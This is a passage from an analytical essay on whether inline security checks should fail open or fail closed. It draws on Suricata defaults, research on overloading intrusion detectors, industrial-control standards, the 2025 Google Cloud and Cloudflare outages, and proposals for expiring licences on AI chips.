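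The developers expected trouble with upgrades. In *ips*, a ticket on the project's issue tracker, Julien proposed dropping by default in new installations and leaving upgraded ones unchanged. His colleague Jason Ish pointed out that upgraded systems would have configuration files without the new line. To leave them unchanged, a missing line would have to mean "off", although the developers wanted "on" to be the default. Ish suggested making the change in version 7 and documenting it, and asked why they should wait for version 8.

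Users noticed quickly, and the project's forum has an answer titled *My traffic gets blocked after upgrading to Suricata 7*. It explains how to find the reason for each drop in the logs and how to relax each policy separately, and it calls setting every policy to "ignore" the "nuclear option". One user in *Suricata 7.0.0 unexpected midstream behavior in NFQ mode* was understandably confused, because the comments in the configuration file still gave "ignore" as the default while the program dropped connections. In *Some RDP traffic dropped with no rules set to 'drop'*, a user of version 7.0.10 found that remote-desktop sessions timed out although no rule blocked them and no alert appeared. The sessions worked when he took Suricata out of the network, and setting the exception policy to bypass solved the problem.

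Midstream connections are common because engines lose their record of open connections when they restart. Each of those connections then appears to begin midway. If the policy is to drop them, a restart that takes seconds breaks every long-running session, and users have to reconnect.

Several of the projects that package Suricata softened or reversed the new default:

- The package for pfSense, a widely used free firewall, set the new policies to "ignore", so that version 7 would behave like earlier versions, as *Suricata 7.0.0 Package Update for DEVEL Snapshots* explains.
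- OPNsense, a rival firewall, released its version 24.1 with Suricata 7 on 30 January 2024 and went back to Suricata 6 in a hotfix. OPNsense's *24.1 “Savvy Shark” Series* (2024) records that Suricata 7 returned on 20 February, after the developers had adjusted for the changed defaults. In March they changed two of the policy settings again because the defaults would hurt inline use.
- IPFire, a third firewall, chose "pass-packet" in April 2024. The commit message in Tremer (2024), in *IPFire 2.x development tree branch, master, updated*, explains that Suricata then skips the packet that caused the exception and goes on to process the rest of the connection.
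- NixOS, a Linux distribution, kept the strict default, according to MyNixOS's *services.suricata.settings.exception policy*.

Four packagers are a small sample, and the forum threads come from people whose traffic stopped. Someone whose overloaded engine let packets through uninspected had nothing to report, an asymmetry that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. The threads therefore show where the pressure on a default comes from, but not whether the strict default was a mistake. Some of the trouble came from ordinary bugs. The pfSense package's maintainer, bmeeks, warned of one in version 7 that was likely to stall all TCP traffic in inline mode if the user changed the midstream policy from "ignore". An administrator who tried to fail closed on a few odd connections could therefore lose nearly all traffic.

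### Failures that an attacker causes

Attackers can also overload a monitor on purpose, as the security researchers Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham described in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), a paper on passive intrusion detectors. A firewall that crashes and stops all traffic still protects the network behind it, but a detector that crashes leaves the network reachable and unwatched, so an intruder gains by crashing it before the real attack begins. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a detector has limited processor time, memory, disk space and network capacity, and that outsiders choose much of the traffic that uses these up. They tested four commercial systems against several kinds of attack and reported that all four were vulnerable.

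Their argument extends to an inline device with fail-open enabled. They also warned that an attacker can provoke a system that blocks suspicious traffic into blocking legitimate users.

A small amount of traffic can overload a detector. In *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (2006), Randy Smith, Cristian Estan and Somesh Jha constructed packets that took Snort up to 1.5 million times as long to inspect as harmless ones, because its rules made it do more work on them. In an experiment on a live system, 4 kilobits a second of such traffic was enough to keep Snort disabled indefinitely. That is 1/250,000 of the capacity of the office's gigabit link, far too little to stand out on a traffic graph.

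In the same paper, the researchers tested a fix that changed how Snort searched for matches. It kept the inspection time of their hostile packets within ten times that of ordinary ones, and Snort then detected all the intrusions in the test. These measurements describe Snort as it was in 2006 and shouldn't be applied to current versions. Still, a buyer can learn little from average speed about how long a device will take to inspect the slowest packet an attacker can devise.

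An attacker can sometimes stop inspection by exploiting a flaw in the engine instead of overloading it. In January 2022 Cisco disclosed CVE-2022-20685, a flaw in the part of Snort that reads Modbus, a protocol for industrial equipment. Uri Katz of the security company Claroty found it. A remote attacker without a password could make the Snort process hang, which stopped inspection. The flaw also affected Cisco products that used Snort. The developers fixed it in later releases.

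### What induced failure does to the comparison

The office's earlier comparison used $100,000 an hour for D, $5,000 for H and a loss of $5 million per successful attack, and it treated failures and attacks as independent.

Suppose that, on top of the accidents, attackers disable the IPS and break in while it is disabled g times a year. They can do this only if the device fails open. If it fails closed, other people may crash it just to cut the office off, for k hours a year. Then

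yearly cost of failing open = $43,800 + g × $5,000,000

yearly cost of failing closed = $876,000 + k × $100,000

If no outages are deliberate, the two costs are equal when g is about 0.17, or one break-in every six years. Spread over the 8.76 unchecked hours in a year, that rate of break-ins raises H from $5,000 to $100,000 an hour, which equals D.

| Break-ins by induced failure, if fail-open | Deliberate outage, if fail-closed | Yearly cost, fail-open | Yearly cost, fail-closed |
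|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $43,800 | $876,000 |
| One in 20 years | None | $293,800 | $876,000 |
| One in 2 years | None | $2,543,800 | $876,000 |
| One in 2 years | 20 hours a year | $2,543,800 | $2,876,000 |

The last row matters because Smith, Estan and Jha needed so little traffic for their attack. If anyone with a slow connection can keep the IPS down, a company that fails closed lets vandals and extortionists shut down its network. Each extra 50 hours of deliberate outage a year costs the company as much as one extra break-in.

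So the decision depends largely on who would attack and why, and few companies could estimate g reliably. An intruder needs both a way to disable the engine and a target behind it that only the IPS was protecting. Someone who can already evade the rules has no reason to crash the engine. One such break-in in twenty years may be too high an estimate for an ordinary office and could be far too low for a defence contractor. If a control's own user wanted it to fail, that user would choose the value of g.

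Failing closed also protects a network only as long as the operator tolerates the outages. A Fortinet employee, vprabhu_FTNT, suggests enabling fail-open as a temporary workaround when repeated IPS crashes disrupt production, until Fortinet finds a permanent fix. That is sensible advice when the crashes are accidental, but an attacker who can repeatedly crash a fail-closed device could pressure the operator into enabling fail-open, and would not need access to the settings to do so.

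### Alerts, limits and spare capacity

Alerts are the easiest defence, and most products can produce them. Palo Alto's firewalls count segments that skipped inspection separately from those they dropped. When a Fortinet firewall runs low on memory, it logs messages, sends alerts to monitoring systems and shows administrators a banner. Suricata can log which exception occurred on each connection and how it responded.

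These signals have gaps. Suricata doesn't log its exception counts if no exception policy is active, so a packager who sets everything to "ignore" can lose the counts as well as the blocking. Fortinet's wording can mislead. The sample log line that vprabhu_FTNT reproduces pairs "IPS enter fail open mode" with a packet action of "drop", so an administrator who reads only the first half would conclude that traffic was passing unchecked when the firewall was discarding it. If messages about entering and leaving this mode fill the log, as happens on firewalls that are short of memory or have too small a buffer, staff may stop reading them.

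Alerts also help less when an attacker causes the failure than when it is accidental. They can shorten an unnoticed gap in inspection from two weeks to an hour, but an intruder who has prepared the next step may need only a few minutes. The alert is then useful as a reason to search for a break-in, but only if someone treats every IPS failure as a possible attack until they find another cause.

Rate limits, which cap how much traffic one source may send, help against floods but would do nothing about traffic arriving at 4 kilobits a second. A limit on the time spent on each packet works better against inputs that are slow to process, but the device still has to choose whether to pass or drop the packet when the time runs out.

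The office can also use different settings for different parts of its network. Suppose it runs an online shop on one link and its internal servers on another, the shop accounts for 90% of the downtime cost, and 90% of the harm from a break-in would come through the internal link. In the table's third row, failing closed everywhere costs $876,000 a year. If only the internal link fails closed, that link costs $87,600 and the shop about $254,000, for a total of roughly $342,000. The saving disappears if an intruder in the shop's systems can reach the internal servers without passing through another check.

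Not every product allows such a split. Cisco's option applies to a whole inline set, while Fortinet's is a global IPS setting. Palo Alto Networks lets firewall administrators exempt a single troublesome application but advises doing this only when necessary. The exempted application then loses threat inspection at all times.

Spare capacity prevents many accidental overloads. When the pfSense maintainer moved to version 7, he followed the Suricata developers' suggestions and raised the memory limit for streams from 32 to 256 megabytes and for connections from 32 to 128. He warned that machines with less than 4 gigabytes of memory might run short with a large set of rules. Fortinet employee ppatel suggests doubling the IPS buffer as a starting point when normal traffic fills it, but a buffer that is too large can itself push the firewall into its low-memory mode. For the office, doubling a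 64-megabyte buffer gives one more second after inspection stops completely. A faster processor makes hardly any difference when packets take a million times longer to inspect.

Fixing known flaws like the one in Snort's Modbus reader requires a patch, and replacing an engine also interrupts inspection. On accelerated Fortinet firewalls, packets keep arriving while the old engine shuts down and the new one starts, and the firewall drops them because no engine is available to read them. For engine changes on FortiGate firewalls, vprabhu_FTNT suggests enabling fail-open during the work and resetting it afterwards.

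## Industrial plants: standards that ask for fail-closed, and the safety exception

In a factory, refinery or waterworks, some network packets carry instructions to machines. A controller, often a small industrial computer called a PLC (programmable logic controller), reads a temperature sensor and sends an instruction to open a valve. If an inline device between the controller and the valve fails closed, the instruction never arrives. The downtime cost, D, then includes lost production and any resulting damage or injury.

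Plant engineers expect to lose some messages and design for it. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a component fails, industrial equipment typically moves to a preset state that prevents injury and damage, and that a loss of network communication can trigger this. (Operational technology is NIST's term for computers that monitor or control physical equipment.) A security device that fails closed will therefore often stop a production line without hurting anyone. But stopping can cause other problems. In the guide's example, a valve that fails in the closed position interferes with cooling.

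Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that shuts a process down when, for example, the pressure passes a limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart from the control network, so a failed network device couldn't affect it. According to Processing Magazine's *Silent failure*, these systems increasingly have network connections. If an inline device on such a connection fails closed, it may hold up a message the safety system needs. If it fails open, an attacker may be able to reach the equipment that is supposed to catch dangerous faults, so the exposure cost, H, includes physical harm too.

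A bypass relay doesn't remove the problem, because control traffic runs on a schedule and the bypass takes time to start. Stouffer and colleagues describe a control centre that polls its field equipment every five seconds. With Stormshield's timings for its built-in bypass, a power cut could interrupt up to three of those polls, and a software hang could interrupt between 12 and about 50. A PLC usually exchanges messages with its machine much more often than every five seconds. If the plant's equipment shuts down at the first missed message, the line stops even though the relay worked. The guide therefore advises plants to define how much lost communication their equipment can tolerate.

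### Did plants refuse inline prevention?

TXOne Networks sells intrusion-prevention devices for plants. Its paper *Security That Cannot Become the Outage* claims that most people in charge of plant networks refused inline security because a failed device would halt production, and that detection-only products dominate the market for this reason. To address this, TXOne builds a bypass relay into every EdgeIPS device. A Machine Design article about Moxa's industrial IPS also calls these systems difficult to deploy in plants, where availability and performance come first. Both companies profit from the idea that older products were unsuitable, and TXOne cites no survey.

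Stouffer and colleagues, who aren't selling a product, support part of the claim. They advise organizations to consider how an IPS's automated responses could affect a plant before installing one, and suggest that some may prefer to place it higher up the network, for example in the buffer zone between the plant and the office. They also report that plants typically monitor their networks through spanning ports or passive taps. That fits TXOne's account of what operators bought, but it doesn't establish why they bought it, since passive sensors are also the more common choice in ordinary networks.

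TXOne's claim is also too broad. Firewalls are inline devices, and the NIST guide describes them as typically the main protection for industrial equipment. Plants seem to have accepted inline devices that enforce fixed rules at the edge of a network, but to have been much warier of inline devices that sit near the machines and judge whether a message looks like an attack.

The relay addresses only part of that concern. It acts when the device loses power or develops a fault, but not when a healthy IPS mistakes an unusual command for an attack and blocks it. This risk is the reason for NIST's warning about automated responses. It is also why the guide suggests that antivirus software in a plant should notify staff about a suspicious file instead of quarantining it.

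Device failures become frequent when a plant has many devices. TXOne gives a mean time between failures of 700,000 hours, or about 80 years for one device. A plant with 100 of them would have a failure roughly every 7,000 hours, a little under ten months. Such figures are usually hardware predictions that leave out software crashes. If the devices failed closed, each failure would stop part of the plant's production. TXOne also claims full operational continuity across more than 3,600 deployments, but without the number of devices that failed, it is hard to tell how often the relay had to work.

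Plants also have good reason to use inline devices. Industrial equipment can be decades old, and some of it runs operating systems that no longer receive updates. Stouffer and colleagues suggest that plants can use an IPS to block attacks on known flaws until they have a chance to patch, and can put a small inline device in front of equipment that they can't patch. An hour without inspection may therefore expose more in a plant than in an office with up-to-date computers.

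### What the standards ask for

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a boundary control, SC-7. As reproduced in FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, SC-7 requires organizations to monitor and control traffic at a system's external interfaces and at "key" internal ones. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, adds that nothing may cross from publicly accessible components to internal networks without inspection and authorization. A relay that connected the two during a failure would break this rule while engaged.

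Under SC-7(18), an optional addition, a system must not enter an "unsecure" state when a boundary device fails, and the failure must not let outside information in, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*. That rules out a plain bypass, but either stopping the traffic or switching to a standby device that keeps enforcing the rules would comply. The Defense Department's rule for intrusion-prevention devices, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015), offers the same alternatives.

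Stouffer and colleagues adapt the catalogue to industrial systems, extending SC-7(18) to more systems but also loosening it. NIST sorts systems by the impact of a breach into low, moderate and high. The general catalogue applies SC-7(18) to high-impact systems, and the industrial version adds moderate-impact ones. But Stouffer and colleagues also tell the organization to select an appropriate failure mode, and give as examples "permit or block all communications". A device that permits all communications when it fails is hard to describe as failing secure. Their reason is that industrial systems, unlike others, have a physical part whose failure mode matters.

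Two further controls in the guide cover how equipment behaves when it fails. SC-24, "fail in known state", calls for the organization to choose a state that suits the function, and is the source of the warning about valves and cooling. SI-17 calls for fail-safe procedures, which should take account of human safety and can be provided by mechanical and analogue systems. The guide adds SI-17 at every impact level, partly to create a written record of how the organization decided what should happen after each kind of failure.

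NIST's older *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* advises placing blocking sensors inline, but the industrial guide qualifies that advice with its caution about where in a plant to put an IPS.

The main international standards on industrial security are the IEC 62443 series. Part 3-3 sets requirements for whole control systems and, as Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains, defines capability levels that a plant can compare with its own target. Requirement SR 5.2 covers the boundaries between zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. Its "fail close" enhancement calls for the system to be able to stop all communication across a boundary when the protection there fails, provided that this does not interfere with safety functions.

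IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the series that covers individual products, requires network devices to fail closed. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance list for plant supervision software, marks this requirement "not applicable" because the job falls to the firewall or similar device at the boundary. The requirement's wording may change, because a draft amendment listed in ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) modifies the clause on zone boundaries.

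IEC 62443-4-2 makes similar allowances for controls unrelated to network boundaries. It calls for products to lock out users after repeated wrong passwords, but advises against automatic lockouts at workstations where an operator may have to respond to an emergency. It also provides for supervisors to temporarily override access rules. In both cases, access is denied by default, with an exception where denial could stop someone from preventing an accident.

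### The same device in two places

Suppose a plant installs the same model of IPS twice, once at the plant's boundary with the office network and once on the link between a PLC and the machine it controls. Each device has 99.9% availability, so it is down for 8.76 hours a year, and each failure lasts one hour. The money figures here are invented.

If the outer device fails closed, the machines keep running under their local controllers, but the plant loses new orders, remote maintenance and reports, which costs $2,000 an hour. If it fails open, anyone who has broken into the office network can try to reach every machine. Suppose an attack that only this device would have stopped arrives once every 2,000 hours of unchecked traffic and costs $20 million. H is then $10,000 an hour.

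If the inner device fails closed, the machine stops, and lost production costs $50,000 an hour. Suppose also that one stop in 500 causes a $10 million accident, which adds $20,000 to the expected cost of every stop, however short. An attacker would have to get past the outer boundary to reach this link, so suppose a $20 million attack occurs only once every 50,000 unchecked hours. The expected loss from attacks, H, is then $400 per unchecked hour.

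| Location | Yearly cost, fail-closed | Yearly cost, fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary | $17,520 | $87,600 |
| Controller to machine | $613,200 | $3,504 |

The outer device should fail closed and the inner one should fail open, at a total cost of about $21,000 a year. If a plant had to use the same setting for both, the cost would be about $91,000 a year with both failing open and about $631,000 with both failing closed. That difference may explain why people who run plants say that security devices must always pass traffic, even though the rule is wrong for the outer boundary.

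The answer for the inner link doesn't depend on putting a price on an injury, which many companies would refuse to do. With these figures, stops would cause an accident about once in 57 years, while the unchecked hours would let an attack through about once in 5,700 years.

Fail-open would stop being the cheaper setting if intruders could get past the inner device by crashing it and succeeded more than about once in 33 years. They would already have to be inside the plant's network to try, but that margin is still thin for a plant that a hostile government might target. Failing closed would also let those intruders stop the machine easily, so it is better to keep them out at the network boundary.

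Some plants can reduce the disruption from failing closed at the boundary even further. Stouffer and colleagues describe one-way data gateways. If such a gateway only sends reports out of the plant, its failure stops the reports to the office but doesn't affect the machines. IEC 62443 also lists "island mode", the ability to cut a zone off deliberately. A plant that can run that way for days loses little when its outer firewall fails closed.

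Whether a link is "inner" depends on who can reach it. A water company's control centre may send commands to a pumping station many miles away over a radio link or the internet. Failing closed would cut the controller off from the machine, and failing open would leave unchecked a link that outsiders can reach, so neither setting is good there. A standby device or a second communication path would be more useful there than in the other two locations, and the NIST guide adds alternate communication paths to its requirements for high-impact systems.

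### How much the operator still decides

Like the example, these standards together favor failing closed at the outer boundary and putting the process and its safety functions first near the machines. But they leave much of the decision to the operator. SC-7 doesn't define which internal interfaces are "key", so an operator can reasonably decide that the link between a PLC and its machine isn't one. At the outer boundary, the industrial version of SC-7(18) lets the organization permit all traffic if it considers that appropriate.

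The IEC requirement applies mainly to system builders. It covers only the capability to fail closed, so a plant can buy a certified firewall and turn the setting off. Enhancements such as fail-close generally apply only at the higher security levels in the IEC series, so an operator that sets a low target level may never have to meet them.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, which own many of the plants it describes. NIST also began revising it in January with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which was open until 23 February.

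Processing Magazine reports that IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems, has required a security risk assessment since 2016, yet companies commonly leave it to the IT department. The requirement can then have little effect, because the people who understand what happens when a valve loses its signal may have no part in deciding how the firewall should fail. NIST's request for a written record could help, because someone has to sign a decision that would otherwise have been a factory default.

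Leaving the choice to the operator is reasonable when the operator bears the consequences either way. A factory that sets its boundary to fail open risks its own machines and production, so it will probably take some care over the setting. The case is weaker for a chemical plant beside a town, because the neighbours would breathe whatever leaked, while only the company would pay for lost production.

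## The Google Cloud and Cloudflare outages of 2025: checks that failed closed and were redesigned

Cloud companies run inline checks on behalf of their customers. Google Cloud, which rents out computing and storage, checks each request from a customer's program before acting on it. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. When one of these checks fails closed, it stops traffic for many companies at once, few of which had any say in how the check fails. This happened three times in 2025. Both companies published detailed reports and promised to make some of their checks fail open.

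### Google Cloud, 12 June

Programs use Google Cloud by sending requests to its APIs (application programming interfaces), for instance to store a file or start a virtual machine. Software called Service Control sits in the path of these requests and handles authorization, policy and quota for every one, according to the network-monitoring service ThousandEyes (2025). It checks whether the customer may do what the request asks and whether the customer has used up its allowance.

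Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control and released it region by region, so that a fault would show up in one place first. But the new code did nothing until Google entered a policy that used it, so the faulty part never ran during the rollout.

On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields went into the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's database copies them to every region within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, its new code tried to use data that didn't exist and crashed. In every region, the program restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

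Only the quota check was faulty, but it ran in the same program as the other checks. With that program down, nothing could approve requests, so even customers far below their quotas received "503" (service unavailable) errors. Google listed more than 70 affected cloud products, plus Gmail, Google Drive and other office tools, but did not say what share of traffic was affected. Virtual machines and data streams that were already running continued to work.

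Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes of the start of the outage, they had used an existing "red button" to switch off the new code everywhere. Google therefore recovered by manually skipping the broken check, which a fail-open design would have done automatically. In the large us-central1 region, however, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the policy database at once and overloaded it. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Google put the outage at three hours, although the last product didn't recover until 6:18 p.m.

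### Cloudflare, 18 November

Cloudflare's Bot Management scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program, and customers can use the score to block bots. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), explains that the scoring model reads a "feature file" listing the traits it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

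At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The query that builds the feature list didn't specify which part of the database to read, and with the new permissions it returned duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the bad version had more than 200. (Prince also describes the file as doubling in size, which wouldn't take 60 features past 200, so one of these figures must be imprecise.) The proxy, the software that handles each request, reserved memory for at most 200 features.

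Cloudflare's newer proxy checked for this limit but had no way to handle a file that exceeded it, so the software stopped with an error. Every request passes through the proxy's modules before Cloudflare delivers it, so when the proxy could not score a request, Cloudflare did not deliver it and the visitor saw an error page.

Finding the cause took hours, partly because the network kept recovering and then failing again. Only some of the database servers had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, although another company hosted it. Some engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare stopped distributing the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place everywhere by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

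Prince's timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28, so the main failure lasted about three hours, but Cloudflare's later repair plan gives its length as about two hours and ten minutes. Prince doesn't give a percentage of traffic, but he writes that most of the network's core traffic stopped flowing, which hadn't happened since 2019.

### Two proxies and one bad file

Cloudflare was moving customers from its old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. Both proxies received the same bad file on the same day but handled it differently. Other Cloudflare products that lost a dependency that day also responded differently from one another.

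| Check on 18 November | Response to the failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bot Management, new proxy | Stopped with an error | Error pages |
| Bot Management, old proxy | Scored every request zero | Real visitors blocked on sites that block bots, no effect on sites that ignore the scores |
| Access (logins to companies' internal applications) | Refused most new logins | Users locked out, existing sessions unaffected |
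| Email Security | Processed mail without one source of data on suspicious senders | Less accurate spam detection |

The old proxy was clearly better for customers who didn't use bot scores, because they noticed nothing. A similar customer's whole site could go down on the new proxy because of a check it had never relied on. Cloudflare's engineers took advantage of this difference during the outage by moving Access and Workers KV, a storage service that other products depend on, back to the old proxy at about 13:05, and errors fell.

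Among customers who did use the scores, those that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real people, because a score of zero marks a request as coming from a bot. For these sites, the old proxy kept running but effectively failed closed. To fail open, it would have had to give every request a score that the customer's rules would accept, or no score at all. Software that continues with a default value can therefore fail open or closed, depending on the value.

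This also falls short as an experiment because Prince doesn't say how many customers were on each proxy, and Cloudflare didn't assign them at random. More importantly, sites on the old proxy that relied on the scores blocked too much traffic, so the comparison provides a lot of evidence about the downtime cost, D. It provides almost none about the exposure cost, H, which here is the harm bots would have done in three hours without scoring.

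Access, by contrast, arguably failed in the right way. Prince points out that none of the users who failed to log in reached the application they wanted. For most companies, a login check that let everyone in for an hour and a half would have been far worse than one that let nobody in.

### Cloudflare, 5 December

Seventeen days later, a repair to another check caused the next outage. Researchers had just disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers began raising the limit on how much of each request its web application firewall held in memory, in stages from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, so that the firewall could catch attempts to exploit the flaw.

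An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Engineers didn't need it at the time, so they turned it off with a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The change went out through a system that updates the entire network within seconds, rather than in stages.

Nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule like this one, which starts another set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the test rules, but then tried to collect their results, found none and stopped with an error. Because it was handling customers' requests at the time, it returned an error page instead of the website. The bug had been in the code for many years.

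The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected customers who were on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic, so the outage was equivalent to losing all HTTP traffic for about seven minutes. The new proxy handled the change without error, so customers using it, who had suffered more in November, fared better this time.

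Failing open would have been riskier in December than in November. If the old proxy had responded to the error by delivering requests without applying the firewall rules, those sites would have stayed up but unprotected in the same week that Cloudflare was hurrying to block attacks on a newly published flaw.

The accident also shows that a switch for disabling a check is itself software that can fail. Cloudflare had promised more killswitches after its November outage. Google's red button worked but took 40 minutes to apply.

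### What the companies promised

About 30 hours after its outage began, Google promised to make Service Control fail open. In its full report, the company committed to splitting Service Control into separate parts, so that "if a corresponding check fails, Service Control can still serve API requests." It also promised to copy global data in stages, to put new features in critical software behind switches that are off by default, and to test error handling better.

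Google named no exceptions to its promise to fail open, although Service Control also decides whether customers are authorized. BTW Media argues that quota and authorization checks need different treatment. If a quota check fails open, some customers may use more than their share for a few hours, and Google can cap the excess or settle the bill afterwards. Strangers may read or delete a customer's data if an authorization check fails open, and nobody can undo that. Google probably meant only quota checks, but the text of the promise doesn't limit it to them.

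Google set no deadlines for this work and doesn't seem to have reported what it has finished, so customers can't tell which of Service Control's checks now fail open.

Cloudflare was slower than Google to commit to failing open but has since reported in more detail. Prince's first list of repairs, after the November outage, mentioned only a review of how each module fails. Cloudflare made the commitment on the day of the December outage, when it said it was removing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" from the critical parts of its network. If a configuration file was corrupt or too large, the software would log the error and return to a known good state, or "pass traffic without scoring". Cloudflare added that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

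Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published on 19 December, describes two defaults that would have helped in the November outage. The software that read the feature file could have used validated defaults, though this would have lost some recent tuning. If the Bot Management module had still failed, the proxy could have let the traffic through with an acceptable score. Cloudflare aimed to finish the main work by the end of March 2026.

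The work finished slightly late, in the spring. Cloudflare's software now tries the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, it fails open or closed depending on a review of each case. Bot Management rejects a file it can't read and keeps using the old one, failing open only if there is no old file. Bot tactics rarely change completely within an hour, so a slightly outdated file probably protects almost as well. I think this is the most useful repair on either company's list.

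During both outages, Cloudflare's security controls kept its engineers from using internal tools they needed for the repair. Cloudflare then built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services instead of loosening the check, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026. These backups are closer to a high-availability pair than to a bypass switch.

Cloudflare's account of the finished work names only Bot Management as a check that fails open. It doesn't state whether the web application firewall fails open or closed, or mention the choice between the two that customers were probably going to get. A company that relies on the firewall would need to ask Cloudflare how it behaves when it fails.

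### What people notice

Many people outside Google noticed the June outage before Google announced it. Ventrata, whose online checkout and payments were failing, reported a problem with Google Cloud 42 minutes after the outage began (*Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025). Google's first notice was delayed until 19 minutes after that because its public status system was also down. In December, Cloudflare's automated alerts led it to declare an incident within three minutes.

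Unchecked traffic is much less visible than an outage. If Bot Management had failed open on 18 November, Cloudflare's chart of error pages would have stayed flat. Bots would have copied content, tried stolen passwords and bought up stock, but many sites see some of this every day. A customer who discovered a hijacked account in January would have had little reason to connect it with three hours of unchecked traffic in November.

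Email Security came closest to failing open that day. Prince reports less accurate spam detection and "no critical customer impact observed". That may well be true, since a few hours of extra spam does little harm. But the absence of complaints is weak evidence, because a fraudulent email let through by the missing data would look like any other that got through.

Outages can also lead customers to create security gaps. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies, including what emergency changes they had made to DNS or routing, who had approved them, and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. A company can get back online by pointing its web address straight at its own servers, but this removes Cloudflare's protection. If nobody reverses the change, it resembles a forced bypass that was never switched off. This risk is an argument for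 failing open, because a provider that drops its checks for an hour may do less damage than customers who bypass all of them for a month.

The companies' engineers therefore had precise figures for D and almost none for H when they wrote their plans. They may still have chosen correctly, since H over a few hours is probably small for bot scores and quotas, and the losses from the outages were real. But reports like these would push a company towards failing open even where H was large. The same bias appears in the complaints about products that drop traffic when overloaded.

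### Could they have kept the checks strict?

All three outages began with a change that reached the whole network within seconds. Releasing such changes in stages and checking the data before using it would have prevented the failures without letting any unchecked traffic through.

Google says it would have caught the fault in staging if a feature switch had protected the new code. Cloudflare called staged configuration changes the most important part of its plan, and has built a system called Snapstone that releases them gradually, watches for errors and reverses them automatically. Its coding rules now forbid the shortcut that stopped the new proxy in November and require software to validate what it receives. Cloudflare claims these rules would have blocked the code behind both its outages before release.

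If the December change had reached 1% of Cloudflare's traffic first, and monitoring had reversed it after five minutes, the outage would have been equivalent to losing all traffic for three seconds instead of seven minutes.

In the earlier office example, failing open saved about $832,000 a year, and one break-in by induced failure every six years cancelled the saving. If better releases cut accidental failures by 99%, failing open saves only about $8,300 a year, and one such break-in every 600 years cancels it. Staged releases don't stop an attacker who sends hostile traffic, so the case for failing closed gets stronger as accidents become rarer, unless attackers can also crash the check just to cause an outage.

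In these outages the bad data came from the companies' own systems, so an outsider would have had to break into those systems to supply it. Failing open on a corrupt configuration file is therefore safer than failing open whenever a module crashes, because anyone on the internet can send a request designed to cause a crash. Cloudflare's December plan included both kinds of failing open.

Staged releases have limits too. Google released its new code in stages, but the fault got through because no stage ran the faulty code. Speed can also matter, as with Cloudflare's firewall changes in December, although the company now says that near-instant updates are rarely necessary. BTW Media suggests that Google could copy new policies everywhere at once but leave them inactive until they pass a test, which would preserve most of the speed. Some faults will always get through, so someone still has to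 decide what each check does when it fails. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, while the repairs were under way, when some customers who bring their own internet addresses lost their routes to the internet.

On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini AI models. For 1 hour and 58 minutes, many customers who reached the models through Google Cloud received overload errors. Google Cloud reversed the change, added capacity and promised mandatory validation checkpoints and better alerts, but it did not mention letting requests through when the filter is down.

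The outage was much smaller than the one in June, so Google may just have felt less pressure to loosen the filter. But Google also had a good reason to keep it strict. Google said the change caused trouble only with certain requests, which then reduced the capacity of the whole service. If the filter had failed open, anyone who discovered those requests might have been able to switch it off for other users as well as themselves.

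## Expired certificates and licences, and the proposal to license AI chips

The outages at Google and Cloudflare each began with a change. Equipment can also stop working on a date its maker chose years earlier. Many devices and programs hold a certificate (a signed file that proves their identity to other machines) or a licence (a permission to operate), and both usually have an end date. If the software stops working after that date, the check has failed closed even though nothing is broken.

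Since 2024 several researchers have proposed controlling AI chips with licences that expire. A chip would work only while its owner kept obtaining new signed licences, so a government could stop it by refusing to renew them. The chip would also stop if a renewal failed by accident. Three earlier expiries give some idea of how such accidents happen and what makers do afterwards.

### Three dates that stopped working equipment

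At the end of July 2008, VMware released Update 2 for ESX 3.5 and ESXi 3.5, its software for running many virtual machines on one physical server. When an updated server's clock reached 12 August, the software's licence expired. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes this to a "build timeout", an end date in the code that the developers had mistakenly left switched on. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, according to eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008), but customers couldn't start others, wake suspended ones or move any to another server.

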